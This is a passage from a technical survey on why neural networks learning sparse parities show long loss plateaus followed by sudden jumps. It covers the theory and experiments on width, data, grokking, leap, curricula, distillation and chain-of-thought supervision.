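The same equation shows why the sizes and signs of the starting weights matter so much. With k = 4, the time to divergence is inversely proportional to the square of the starting value, so relevant weights that start at 0.5 instead of 1 take four times as long. If one of the four started at −1 and the others at 1, their product would be negative and all four would shrink towards zero. Under exact gradient flow they would never recover, though the noise in a real training run could push them away from zero. Barak and colleagues also proved that training this network on random examples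 succeeds with a suitable schedule of step sizes.

In this network, the error rate stays flat but the correlation loss does not. That loss is −v⁴, which falls from −1 to −10,000 as v rises from 1 to 10. The output has a typical size of about 10,000 from the start, so its correlation with the label, relative to that size, is only 0.0001 at v = 1 and about 0.0015 at v = 2. In the ordinary networks, both the loss and the error rate stayed flat.

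### Measuring progress during the plateau

The exact solution applies only to the disjoint-PolyNet, so Barak and colleagues looked for the same slow growth in networks they couldn't solve exactly. They used progress measures, quantities computed from a network's internals that change steadily while its loss stays flat.

One of them is weight movement, the distance of the weights from their starting values. It rose during the plateau, well before the loss fell. The weights on the working switches grew gradually, while the error rate changed abruptly.

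Researchers can easily compute how far the weights have moved without knowing which inputs determine the parity. But movement alone is ambiguous evidence of learning, because batch noise also moves the weights, even in a network that will never learn. Movement concentrated on the inputs that determine the parity is much stronger evidence, but checking for it requires knowing which inputs those are.

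The other measure is the Fourier gap during training. The calculation with the majority function describes only the first gradient, and the weights soon stop being equal. Barak and colleagues therefore recomputed the Fourier coefficients from the weights of partly trained networks and found that the relevant coordinates kept their advantage. This supports the assumption behind the slow drift, that many small steps keep moving the weights in a useful direction. However, they observed this only in the networks they trained, and nobody has derived it for ReLU networks in general from the first gradient alone.

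Measuring the Fourier gap, like measuring concentrated weight movement, requires knowing the set S. Both measures can therefore explain a plateau once the solution is known, but they can't predict an unknown ability. They are strong evidence that the network makes progress before the loss drops. Researchers have since looked for similar measures inside transformers, where the solution is harder to describe.

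### Starting weights and the reach of the proofs

The proofs for ordinary networks rely on weights that start at exactly +1 or −1. Real networks usually start with weights drawn from a continuous distribution, often a Gaussian, and for large parities this changes the result completely.

The cause is again the size of the Fourier coefficients. If the neuron's weights are all +1 or −1, its activity has a correlation of magnitude about 0.04 with the parity of all 101 switches on a panel. For Gaussian weights, Shoshani and Shamir proved that the average squared correlation with a parity of k switches is below 6e^(−k/4), which puts the typical correlation here below 0.00001. Equal weights make the neuron's activity depend only on how many switches are at +1, and that number also determines the full parity. With unequal weights, the activity also depends on which switches are at +1.

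*Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference carries over to training. Gradient descent on an ordinary network can efficiently learn the parity of all n inputs if the weights start at +1 or −1. Adding Gaussian noise to those starting weights prevents this if the noise is large enough, and the amount required doesn't grow with n. The network can still learn the parity efficiently when the noise has a standard deviation of up to about 1/n. What happens between these two levels is an open question.

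These results are consistent with the experiments on sparse parities, in which networks with Gaussian starting weights succeeded. For k = 4, Shoshani and Shamir's upper limit on the average squared correlation is 2.2, which rules nothing out because a squared correlation can't exceed 1. But the results show that we can't assume a proof for starting weights of +1 and −1 also holds for the weights most developers use.

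The table sets the theorems beside the experiments.

| Network | Parities | Starting weights | Examples per step | Learns the parity | Long plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of ReLU neurons (Barak and colleagues) | Even k | +1 or −1 | About nᵏ | Proved | Not covered |
| One hidden layer with activation zᵏ and sign steps (Kou and colleagues) | k up to about √n | +1 or −1 | About n^(k−1) | Proved | Not covered |
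| Disjoint-PolyNet under gradient flow (Barak and colleagues) | k ≥ 3, one working switch per block | All 1 | Exact average | Proved | Proved |
| The 15 architectures in the experiments (Barak and colleagues) | n from 10 to 30, k from 2 to 4 | Uniform, Gaussian, or +1 and −1 | 1 to 1,024 | Observed | Observed in all but two |

Only the last row covers an ordinary ReLU network that starts from Gaussian weights and trains on small batches. The explanation for that case combines a proof about a simpler network, a calculation about the first gradient and measurements taken during training. All three agree, which makes steady hidden growth much more plausible than random search, but they don't prove it for this network.

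A different kind of network gives some independent support for the idea that flatness, not a trap, delays learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers the parity of all n inputs in a tree tensor network, which combines its inputs two at a time through a binary tree of small multiplications. It proves that no false minimum blocks the way to the solution, so there is always a path along which the loss goes down. But from a state in which the network has learned the parity "halfway", any such path has order at least n/2, which means roughly that the loss at first falls only in proportion to the distance moved raised to the power n/2 or more. With 20 inputs, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by about 10⁻¹⁰.

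The disjoint-PolyNet's loss is flat in the same way near zero, where it equals −vᵏ. With k = 4, raising v from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.0001. Because k is the number of inputs in the parity, gradient descent can still follow the slope when the parity involves only a few inputs, but the slope can be too small to use when it involves all of them.

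## Trading data, width, training time and luck

In most of the experiments so far, the network received fresh random examples at every step, for as long as it needed them. Real datasets have a fixed size, so Edelman and colleagues trained networks on repeated passes over m examples and studied what can make up for a shortage of data. A larger network, longer training or more attempts can all help, and the SQ bound limits how far they can replace one another.

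### The SQ bound as a budget

Suppose a network has r parameters and trains for T steps. Each step computes one slope per parameter, and each slope counts as one statistical query, so training makes rT queries. If each slope is averaged over m examples, each query eliminates at most about m candidate sets, so the whole run eliminates at most about rTm.

If that is 1% of all candidates, there must be at least one parity that the network fails to detect from 99% of its random starting weights. With δ for the chance that a run succeeds, Edelman and colleagues' version of the bound is that learning every k-parity requires

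r × T × m > δ × C(n, k) / 2

up to logarithmic factors. With 100 switches, of which six work, C(n, k) is about 1.19 billion, and half of that is 596 million. Each row of the table describes a run that only just meets the condition.

| What the run relies on | Parameters | Steps | Examples | Highest possible chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1,000 | 60 | 10,000 | About 100% |
| Network size | 600,000 | 10 | 100 | About 100% |
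| Training time | 1,000 | 6,000 | 100 | About 100% |
| Luck | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 1% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes about 100 attempts on average to get one success. The attempts can share the same 100 examples, but together they take 6,000 steps, as many as the single long run, so relying on luck doesn't save computation.

These budgets are minimums, and meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. Real networks need far more, as in the earlier calculation of 94 million examples for a single ReLU neuron when six of 51 switches work. Greater width or longer training can't reduce m below the roughly 30 examples needed to identify the right set.

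Exhaustive search can make all of these trades. Checking the candidates one by one takes few examples and about nᵏ steps. Checking them all at once replaces steps with parallel queries, and checking a random tenth of them gives a one-in-ten chance of success. It is less obvious that gradient descent can do the same. A very wide network can fit its data while each weight hardly moves, but then it only recombines the random features it started with. Edelman and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kamath and colleagues that this kind of learning needs about nᵏ examples however wide the network is. Extra width can therefore reduce the data needed only if the network learns new features.

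### Width as a parallel search

Edelman and colleagues changed the starting weights to show that a wider network can learn from less data. Each hidden neuron starts with a weight of 1 on s randomly chosen switches and 0 on the others, which they call sparse initialisation. Training can then change any of the weights.

If the s switches happen to include all k working ones, the neuron's Fourier gap is larger because it has far fewer switches to choose from. About s^(k−1) examples are then enough to find the working switches, compared with n^(k−1) for a neuron that starts with all n switches. The table shows this for six working switches out of 100.

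| Switches a neuron starts with | Chance that they include all six | Examples needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Certain | 1 |
| 50 | 1 in 75 | 1/32 |
| 20 | 1 in 31,000 | 1/3,125 |
| 10 | 1 in 5.7 million | 1/100,000 |

A wide network trains many neurons at once, each with a different random set of switches, so adding width amounts to a parallel search for a lucky neuron. The search needs roughly as many neurons as the odds in the middle column. Starting with 20 switches, for example, multiplies the width by about 31,000 and reduces the data needed by a factor of 3,125. That trade is worthwhile only for someone who can't collect more examples.

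Edelman and colleagues proved that this works for even k when s is large enough. The network needs a width of about (n/s)ᵏ and about (s/k)^(k−1) × n² × log n examples, and the number of steps doesn't depend on n. At one extreme, where s is a fixed share of n, the width stays the same as n grows, and the number of examples grows like n^(k+1), as in Barak and colleagues' proof. At the other extreme, where s is a fixed number, the number of examples grows only like n² log n, but the width grows like nᵏ.

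They also studied neurons that start with fewer switches than the parity contains. Suppose a neuron starts with a weight of 1 on switches 1 and 2, both of which are in the parity, and tiny equal weights on the rest. When x₁x₂ is −1, x₁ and x₂ differ and cancel out, so the tiny weights decide whether the neuron is active. The neuron's activity therefore already depends on part of the parity, and training only has to find the other four switches, even though the first two alone are useless for predicting the parity.

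With six working switches out of 100, a random pair of switches has a 1 in 330 chance of both working. If one neuron with such a pair were enough, a network of 100 neurons would have a 26% chance of containing one, and a network of 1,000 would have a 95% chance. In general, this kind of start needs a width of about (n/k)^s and about (n/k)^(k−s−1) examples. The proof shows that after one step of training, some of the neurons can together approximate the parity, but it doesn't show that further training would make the network rely on them.

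### The success frontier

The theorems use simplified training, so Edelman and colleagues also trained about 200,000 networks in the ordinary way. The panels had 50 to 300 switches, of which three or four worked. The datasets ranged from 100 to a million examples, and the hidden layers from 10 to 100,000 neurons. The team trained 50 networks for each combination and counted a run as successful if the network's error on new examples fell to 10% or less within 100,000 steps.

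Wide networks learned from datasets that were too small for narrow ones. On a grid of width against dataset size, a sloping boundary, which the paper calls a success frontier, separated the combinations that succeeded from those that failed. At some dataset sizes, increasing the width alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

This is an emergent ability by Wei and colleagues' definition. The scoring rule didn't create it, since the narrow networks really were guessing. But the threshold depends on more than the task. A hidden layer of 10 neurons can represent a parity of three or four switches, and the width needed to learn one depended on the amount of data.

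Extra width never clearly hurt. The few drops in success rate, such as from 98% to 96%, were within the margin of error for 50 runs. Classical learning theory would suggest the opposite, since a larger network can memorise a small dataset more easily. The parallel search could explain why width didn't hurt, because each added neuron is another chance of a good start. Sparse starting weights also helped, and two switches per neuron worked best, though Edelman and colleagues don't fully understand why.

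More data, by contrast, sometimes lowered the success rate. At some widths, the rate rose as the dataset grew, then fell, and recovered only with much larger datasets. The dip's position depended on how strongly training pulled the weights towards zero, and the dip disappeared in wider networks. Nobody has explained the dip, and neither the theory nor the experiments are precise enough to predict the smallest workable dataset for a given width.

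Edelman and colleagues tested the idea of lucky neurons directly in a smaller experiment. They trained a network of 100 neurons on a panel with five working switches out of 50 and kept only the five neurons with the largest final weights. They then reset these neurons to their starting weights and retrained them on different random examples. The five neurons learned quickly, whereas most groups of five with new random weights did not. The advantage therefore came from the starting weights, although the test covered only one small network.

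They also tried wide networks and sparse starting weights on 16 real classification problems, which involve predicting a label from a table of numerical measurements. Networks often do worse on such data than random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The label may depend on only a few columns and change abruptly with them, much as in a sparse parity. Wider networks were more accurate on almost all the problems, and sparse starting weights sometimes helped, mostly when data was scarce.

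With the full datasets, the best network had a lower error than the best random forest on seven of the 16 problems, a higher error on eight, and the same error on one. Width helps networks learn from small tabular datasets, but with 1% of the data, the forests still did better on 14 problems, in some cases only slightly.

### Width when data is unlimited

Barak and colleagues found much smaller benefits from width when every example was new. They trained networks with up to three million hidden neurons on panels of 30, 40 and 50 switches, with three working switches in each. The time to success stopped falling once the networks were fairly wide, whereas doubling the number of neurons would have halved the expected time if they were searching independently at random. Further width mainly made unusually slow runs rarer.

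The two results are compatible. With fresh data, the noise in the gradient partly cancels over time, so even an ordinary neuron can pick out the working switches if training runs long enough. A lucky neuron saves some time, but it still has to build up its weights step by step, and adding neurons doesn't shorten that process. With a fixed dataset, every pass reuses the same examples, so their noise never averages out. An ordinary neuron may then never find the working switches, and training may succeed only if the network has a lucky one. Whether a larger network gains an ability can therefore depend on whether data or training time was more limited.

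### Grokking: fitting the data long before learning the rule

A fixed dataset also makes grokking possible, in which a network fits its training examples long before it performs well on new ones. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in networks learning simple arithmetic operations. It differs from the plateaus in the previous section, where the network had nothing to memorise.

Barak and colleagues produced grokking in parities by changing only the number of training examples. A network with 100 hidden neurons generalised without much delay if it had plenty of examples and never learned if it had too few. With an intermediate number, it memorised them first and generalised much later. Edelman and colleagues saw the same pattern near the smallest workable dataset, where success took many more steps, so longer training compensated for having less data.

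Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked inside a network during this delay. The network had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained on 1,000 examples from a panel of 40 switches, three of which worked. At regular points in training, they removed as many of the neurons with the smallest weights as they could without changing the network's predictions, then counted the rest.

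The count fell by orders of magnitude as accuracy on new examples jumped. In five runs, the final networks relied on only six or eight neurons. Giving each combination of three switches its own neuron takes eight, but Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version with six, and they suspect that the trained networks use something similar. A parity of three switches needs only four neurons, but none of the five runs produced that solution.

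The neurons that ended up in this small group had weights about as large as those of the other neurons until shortly before the jump. Then their weights grew rapidly while the others' decayed. Merrill and colleagues describe grokking as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork that computes the parity displaces a dense one that fits only the training examples.

They attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Their loss function is zero for any example the network gets right by a sufficient margin, so once the network has fitted the training data, weight decay has the most influence on the weights. It pushes the network towards solutions that fit the same data with smaller weights. Barak and colleagues also found that weight decay let networks generalise from smaller datasets, although too much stopped them from learning at all.

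The timing fits this account, but timing alone can't show that the growth of the sparse group caused the jump. The measurements are also weaker evidence of steady hidden progress than the earlier experiments, because by Merrill and colleagues' measure, the change inside the network was fairly abrupt and began only slightly before the change in accuracy.

In a follow-up, *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) tried to make the transition easier by adding several mechanisms modelled on the brain to a standard network. Leon tested how much each contributed on sparse parity and a noisy classification problem. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, helped the most, followed by structural sparsification, which thins out the connections. The benefit from sparsification is consistent with Merrill and colleagues' view that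 a sparse solution is important, but the larger effect of homeostasis suggests that sparsity is not the whole explanation.

Grokking doesn't always require weight decay either. Leon describes work from 2024 in which Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without it, using plain gradient descent. In their account, the network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns ones that suit the task. Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. Rubin and colleagues (2024) interpret it as a first-order transition, while Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that it lacks the barrier such a transition would require. The two groups studied different networks, so both could be right about their own case.

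### How few examples are enough

Other researchers have looked for training methods that need fewer examples without a vast increase in width. The method of Kou and colleagues needs only about n^(k−1) examples, largely because it shrinks the weights the network doesn't need. In about half of the neurons, the gradient exactly cancels the weight decay on the working switches, so those weights stay at +1 or −1 while all the others shrink towards zero. In the remaining neurons, every weight shrinks. After a number of steps proportional to k log n, almost the only weights left are those that compute the parity.

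Using only the sign of each gradient entry works well when each input is a separate bit. The signs might be much less informative if each input mixed several bits.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proved a result for more standard training, but only for two working switches. This is the XOR problem, where the label depends on whether the two switches are equal. An ordinary ReLU network can learn it from about n examples, times a power of log n, when both layers train together. Methods that keep the starting features fixed need about n². The result also holds when a rotation mixes the switches together to form the inputs.

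The proof divides training into two phases. At first, the network's output is so small that the neurons hardly affect one another, and the useful part of the weights grows exponentially in many of them. Neurons where this part is large then develop larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster. A small fraction of the neurons can therefore come to dominate the network.

Kou and colleagues also compare their method with a 2023 result by Suzuki and colleagues, who used a form of gradient descent with added noise. Suzuki's method needs only about n examples for any k, but its network width and number of training steps are exponential in n. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and anything that depends only on k or on the target error.

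| Result | Working switches | Examples | Width | Steps | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak and colleagues | Even k | n^(k+1) | Independent of n | n | ReLU, starting weights of +1 or −1, fresh batches of about nᵏ |
| Edelman and colleagues | Even k | n² | nᵏ | Independent of n | ReLU, each neuron starts with a fixed number of switches, one dataset reused |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any k | n | Exponential in n | Exponential in n | Noise added during training, special activation |
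| Kou and colleagues | k up to about √n | n^(k−1) | Independent of n | log n | Activation zᵏ, sign steps, starting weights of +1 or −1 |
| Glasgow | k = 2 | n | At least a power of log n | A power of log n | ReLU, ordinary training of both layers, batches of at least about n |

For 100 switches, n^(k+1) is 10,000 times n^(k−1), so the choice of training method matters a great deal. The results that need the fewest examples for large k need more of something else, such as width. With six working switches, Edelman and colleagues' n² examples are far fewer than Kou and colleagues' n⁵, but the width of Edelman and colleagues' network grows like n⁶, which would mean about a trillion neurons for 100 switches. In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues conjectured that standard training needs about n^(k−1) examples for a k-parity. Glasgow's proof comes closest to everyday practice and agrees with the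 conjecture for k = 2, but that is the only case that Barak and colleagues' theorem on plateaus excludes.

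## What shortens or removes the plateau

A sparse parity has a long plateau because no subset of the input bits except the right one predicts the label better than chance. If smaller subsets also carry some information about the label, a network can find the relevant bits one after another. Researchers have shortened the plateau by changing the target, the inputs, the labels or the order of the examples, and in one experiment a change to the inputs removed it.

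### Two functions of three switches

Compare a parity with a function that contains the same parity as its last term:

f(x) = x₁x₂x₃

g(x) = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three of the n input bits. The values of g are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so its label is graded rather than binary.

As in the earlier calculation, the learning signal for weight i is the average of y xᵢ A(x), where A(x) is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. For g, multiplying the label by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃. The signal for the first weight therefore includes the average of A(x), which is about 1/2 however many switches there are. The signals for the other weights shrink as n grows, so the first weight grows faster than the others.

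Once it dominates, the neuron is active roughly when switch 1 is at +1, and the average of x₁A(x) is then 1/2. Multiplying g by x₂ gives a sum that includes x₁, so the second switch now stands out. Once the neuron is active only when switches 1 and 2 are both at +1, the average of x₁x₂A(x) is 1/4, which makes the third switch stand out.

For f, the signal for the first weight is the average of x₂x₃A(x). This is only about 1/n, up to a constant factor, because the network has not yet found switch 2 or switch 3. The signals for the other two working switches are similarly weak for the same reason, and the network has to find all three at once.

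Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can learn g, but not f, from a number of examples proportional to n. Their proof uses a standard approximation for wide networks. The advantage depends on the network learning new features, since methods with fixed features need about n³ examples for either function.

### Leap

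The same authors generalised the comparison in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023). Any function of the switches is a sum of parities, each with its own coefficient. Put the sets of switches in these parities in some order, S₁, S₂ and so on, and count how many new switches each set adds to the earlier ones. The leap is the largest of these counts, in whichever order makes it smallest:

Leap = min over orderings of max over i of |Sᵢ \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sᵢ₋₁)|

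The function g has a leap of 1 and f has a leap of 3. The number of switches in the longest term doesn't determine the leap. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 1, because the first four terms reveal every switch in the last one, while x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ has a leap of 2.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training on one fresh example per step takes about this many steps, up to logarithmic factors:

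steps ≈ n^max(Leap − 1, 1)

The last column of the table applies the formula to 100 switches and ignores constants, so only the ratios mean much.

| Target | Leap | Steps | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | n | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | n² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | n⁵ | 10 billion |

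Adding one three-switch term to the six-switch parity cuts the predicted time a millionfold.

The theory also predicts the shape of the loss curve. The terms of g are uncorrelated and each contributes 1 to the average squared error, so the error should fall in steps from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. For f, the error should stay at 1 and then fall to 0.

Abbe and colleagues saw such a staircase with a longer target. It had 100 inputs and four terms, the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, so the leaps were 1, 4, 4 and 5. The error fell in four separate drops, which they put at roughly n, n³, n³ and n⁴ steps, with a plateau before each new term.

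For inputs of +1 and −1, the formula remains a conjecture, with rare exceptions allowed where particular coefficients cancel. A version has been proved for a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, when the network is trained one layer at a time and the size of its weights is limited. The proof of the staircase covers only leaps that get larger as training goes on.

The theory also assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as n grows. A function with a separate term for each of many inputs, plus a large parity of them, has a leap of 1. But after finding the inputs, the network would still have to compute the parity, which may itself be hard.

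### Biased switches

In ordinary use nobody gets to add helpful terms to the target. But changing the inputs can have the same effect. Suppose each switch is at +1 with probability p instead of one half, so that its average is μ = 2p − 1. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, start from the fact that the label then correlates with every working switch. The covariance, which is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, is

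Cov(y, xᵢ) = μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1) if switch i works, and 0 if it doesn't

| Chance that a switch is at +1 | Covariance, 6 working switches | Covariance, 20 working switches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.023 | 0.0000014 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 97.5% | 0.075 | 0.037 |
| 99% | 0.036 | 0.027 |

If 20 of 100 switches work and the bias is 97.5%, a few thousand examples would be enough to identify the working switches one at a time. Without the bias, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of 20 switches to choose from.

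*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) connects this to the staircase functions. If we write each switch as its average plus a remainder, xᵢ = μ + cᵢ, the three-switch parity becomes

x₁x₂x₃ = μ³ + μ²(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + μ(c₁c₂ + c₁c₃ + c₂c₃) + c₁c₂c₃

In terms of the remainders, which average zero, this function has a leap of 1. The biased inputs have turned the same rule into a staircase.

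A network trained only on biased inputs still does badly on ordinary, uniform ones. With a bias of 97.5%, an example has two or three of its 100 switches at −1 on average, while an ordinary example has about 50, so the network hasn't seen examples like it. Cornacchia and Mossel therefore train on biased inputs first and then on uniform ones. Presenting easier examples first is called a curriculum.

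They tested this on a parity of 20 switches out of 100, using a network with 100 hidden neurons and measuring its error on uniform inputs throughout. Without a curriculum, the network did no better than guessing after 25,000 epochs (rounds of training). With a first stage at 97.5%, it learned the parity in 16,000 epochs. Its error stayed at one half during the first stage, then dropped quickly to zero once training moved to uniform inputs. When they instead reduced the bias continuously, the error declined slowly to zero, with no plateau.

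Even the plateau in the two-stage run depended on the choice of test inputs. The network was already accurate on biased inputs by the end of the first stage, so testing on those would have shown the improvement much earlier. The experimenters also controlled the timing of the drop, which followed their switch to uniform inputs.

Cornacchia and Mossel proved that a two-stage curriculum can learn the parity of any even number k of working switches among n in about n³k⁸ computations, using a loss function chosen to simplify the proof. For 20 working switches out of 100, that is about 3 × 10¹⁶ computations, far fewer than the number of candidate sets. For six out of 100, it is about 2 × 10¹², more than the 1.2 billion candidate sets, so the guarantee is useful only for larger parities.

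Training on easy examples doesn't always help. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that follow one parity when few switches are at +1 and an unrelated parity when many are, so what a network learns on biased inputs can be useless on the rest. They proved that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this kind. They suspect that a continuous curriculum would succeed, but haven't proved it.

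### The same examples in a different order

This kind of curriculum requires a source of labelled examples with any chosen bias, but most developers have a fixed dataset and can only choose its order. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied datasets in which a small share of the examples are sparse, meaning that few of their switches are at −1, and the rest are uniformly random. A developer can find the sparse examples by counting the switches at −1, without knowing which switches affect the label.

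In most of their experiments, a sparse example had on average one switch in 100 at −1. If that switch works, the label is −1, so a single example can reveal a working switch. In a randomly ordered dataset, these examples are too rare to influence the gradient much.

A network trained on the sparse examples first can provably learn a parity of fixed size on n switches in about n steps. A network of similar size trained on the same data in random order needs at least about n² steps if at least six switches affect the parity and fewer than one example in n⁴ is sparse. With 100 switches, that is fewer than one example in 100 million, so the theorem describes an extreme case. The n² lower bound also applies only to gradient descent with added noise.

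The experiments are closer to practice. For a parity of five switches out of 100, a network trained in random order needed about a million examples when sparse ones were very rare, as many as when there were none. Training on the sparse examples first saved the most data when they made up 1% of the dataset. With this curriculum, 100,000 examples were enough for every size of parity tested, while the larger parities needed more without it. But when half the examples were sparse, training on them first took more steps than random order.

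The curriculum's benefit also varied across other targets. It worked well for x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, but when the two terms involved different variables, it helped the network learn only the first term. It hardly helped with ½(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆), perhaps because x₁x₂ is easy to learn without the curriculum and the sparse examples did little to help the network learn the six-variable term.

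### Learning from a half-trained teacher

The labels can also supply the missing signal. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" network. A teacher that has fully learned a parity gives the student no extra information, because its outputs are just the correct labels. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that a copy of the teacher saved partway through training can be far more useful.

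The teacher network had 50,000 hidden neurons, the student had 100, and the task was to compute the parity of six switches out of 100. The teacher's accuracy rose sharply after about 10 million steps. In each run, the student trained for a million steps on a copy of the teacher from the beginning, middle or end of this rise (9.7, 10.2 or 10.8 million steps), and then on the finished teacher. The student reached 100% accuracy only with the copy from the middle.

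Midway through the teacher's rise in accuracy, its outputs correlated with each of the six working switches separately, but this correlation faded with further training. The half-trained teacher was less accurate but easier to imitate, because the student could learn from its outputs one switch at a time. The researchers converted the outputs almost entirely into yes-or-no answers, so the benefit didn't come from the teacher's degrees of confidence.

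They also proved that a student can learn from two such copies with about 2ᵏn² examples, while learning from the labels alone takes at least about n^(k−1). With six working switches out of 100, those figures are 640,000 and 10 billion, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on the target error. The proof assumes large batches, but the experiments used single examples.

The saving doesn't count the teacher's training, which had to get through its own plateau first. The same correlations wouldn't have given much warning of the teacher's jump, because they became strong only once the jump was under way.

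### Labels for the intermediate steps

A more direct method is to give the network the partial products. The parity of six switches is the last product in a chain that starts with x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃, and adds one switch at a time. If the training data contain a label for each product, the network can identify a pair of switches first and then one more at a time. With 100 switches there are 4,950 possible pairs, followed by 98, 97, 96 and 95 choices for the next switch. The total is 5,336 candidates, compared with 1.2 billion possible sets of six.

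Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in one gradient update when it is trained on the intermediate steps. They used teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct result of each step before it attempts the next. Without labels for the intermediate steps, any gradient method of limited precision needs many more updates. The transformer can also learn efficiently when it generates the whole chain itself instead, if it has extra data for checking its intermediate results.

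*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reports that transformers trained on written-out steps also needed exponentially fewer examples than those trained without them. The analysis covers only parity and assumes that each new step depends on exactly one earlier token.

Writing out the partial products saves the most training, but it also requires the most help, because whoever writes them must already know which switches work. The search has therefore been done before training starts. Ordering examples by the number of switches at −1 requires no such knowledge. For a language model, the equivalent of the partial products would be worked solutions, which people can write only for problems they already know how to solve.

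### Using the same examples twice

Repeating examples can shorten training on some functions without changing the inputs or labels. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that using each batch just twice lets gradient descent overcome the limits set by the leap for a broad class of functions. Symmetric functions are among the exceptions.

Reusing a batch helps partly because the second pass can use transformed labels. The first update depends on the batch's labels, so the network's output on those examples now depends on them too. The second gradient multiplies label and output together, so it can contain terms such as y². This doesn't happen with a fresh batch, because its labels didn't affect the first update.

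To see how y² can help, take

y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

This has a leap of 2, and the label has zero correlation with every single switch. Its square is

y² = 3 + 2(x₁ + x₃ + x₁x₃)

Switches 1 and 3 can now be detected separately, and once they are known, switch 2 can be found from the original label. Squaring thus reduces the leap to 1. It would save more steps for functions with a larger leap. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes polynomials for which known gradient methods need about n^(p−1) examples, while a method that transforms the labels needs only about n. Here p plays a role similar to that of the leap.

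Transforming the label does not help with a pure parity. The label y is always +1 or −1, so y² is always 1. More generally, as in the derivation of the SQ bound, any function of a two-valued label has the form a + by for constants a and b, so every transformation gives the same parity up to these constants, with the same leap.

Changing the loss function doesn't get round this either. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) shows that how hard it is to learn from gradients depends heavily on the loss, and that gradients of the squared loss are no more powerful than queries about correlations with the label. For a two-valued label, correlations are all that any statistical query can measure, so a different loss provides no further information.

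Reusing examples may still reduce the number needed. In their work on leap, Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n^(Leap/2) distinct examples are enough when training can repeat them. For six working switches out of 100, that would be a million instead of 10 billion. Wherever the SQ bound applies, training would still take the same total amount of work, so the network would have to pass over those examples many times.

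### The jump depends on the training as well as the task

Cornacchia and Mossel trained the same network on the same parity and used the same test throughout. The network failed to learn, learned suddenly or learned gradually, depending only on which inputs it received and when. Calling parity "a task that networks learn suddenly" is therefore misleading without saying how they were trained. The same applies to an ability that appears at a certain model size, since different training data might change that size or make the improvement gradual.

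This also limits what pure parity can show about natural tasks. Parity with uniform inputs gives no partial signal, whereas human writing probably includes short sums and simple arguments as well as long sums and hard arguments. If so, most skills should have a smaller leap than a parity of the same size, and long plateaus should be most common where the data lacks easy cases.

Panigrahi and colleagues looked for a similar progression from easy to hard in BERT, a type of language model from 2018 that fills in hidden words. They first used sentences from an artificial grammar. The teacher's loss barely moved for the first 5% of training, fell quickly over the next 20% and then declined slowly. To find out which words the teacher relied on, they hid those around a gap and measured how much its prediction changed. Its reliance on the nearest few words peaked in the middle of the rapid fall,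 and afterwards it relied more on distant ones. The copy saved in the middle of the fall was again the best intermediate teacher.

They found the same three phases, and the same peak in reliance on nearby words, when they trained BERT on Wikipedia and books. A student with a third as many attention heads as its teacher filled in hidden words more accurately when it learned from a series of the teacher's saved copies. This suggests that short-range patterns are a first step in learning real text, as single switches are in learning a staircase function. The evidence is weaker than the parity results because nobody knows the exact rule behind natural text, and because the researchers measured a gain in the student's accuracy rather than the disappearance of a plateau.

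## Whether jumps remain when scores are continuous

All-or-nothing scoring does not create every sudden gain. When a network learns sparse parity, its loss, which is a continuous score, stays as flat as its error rate and then drops with it. The steady progress during the flat period is in the network's weights, so no rescoring of its answers would show it.

Near chance, the loss can even be less sensitive than accuracy. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, is right with probability ½ + ε, and always gives its answer that same probability. Its average loss is then

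loss ≈ log 2 − 2ε²

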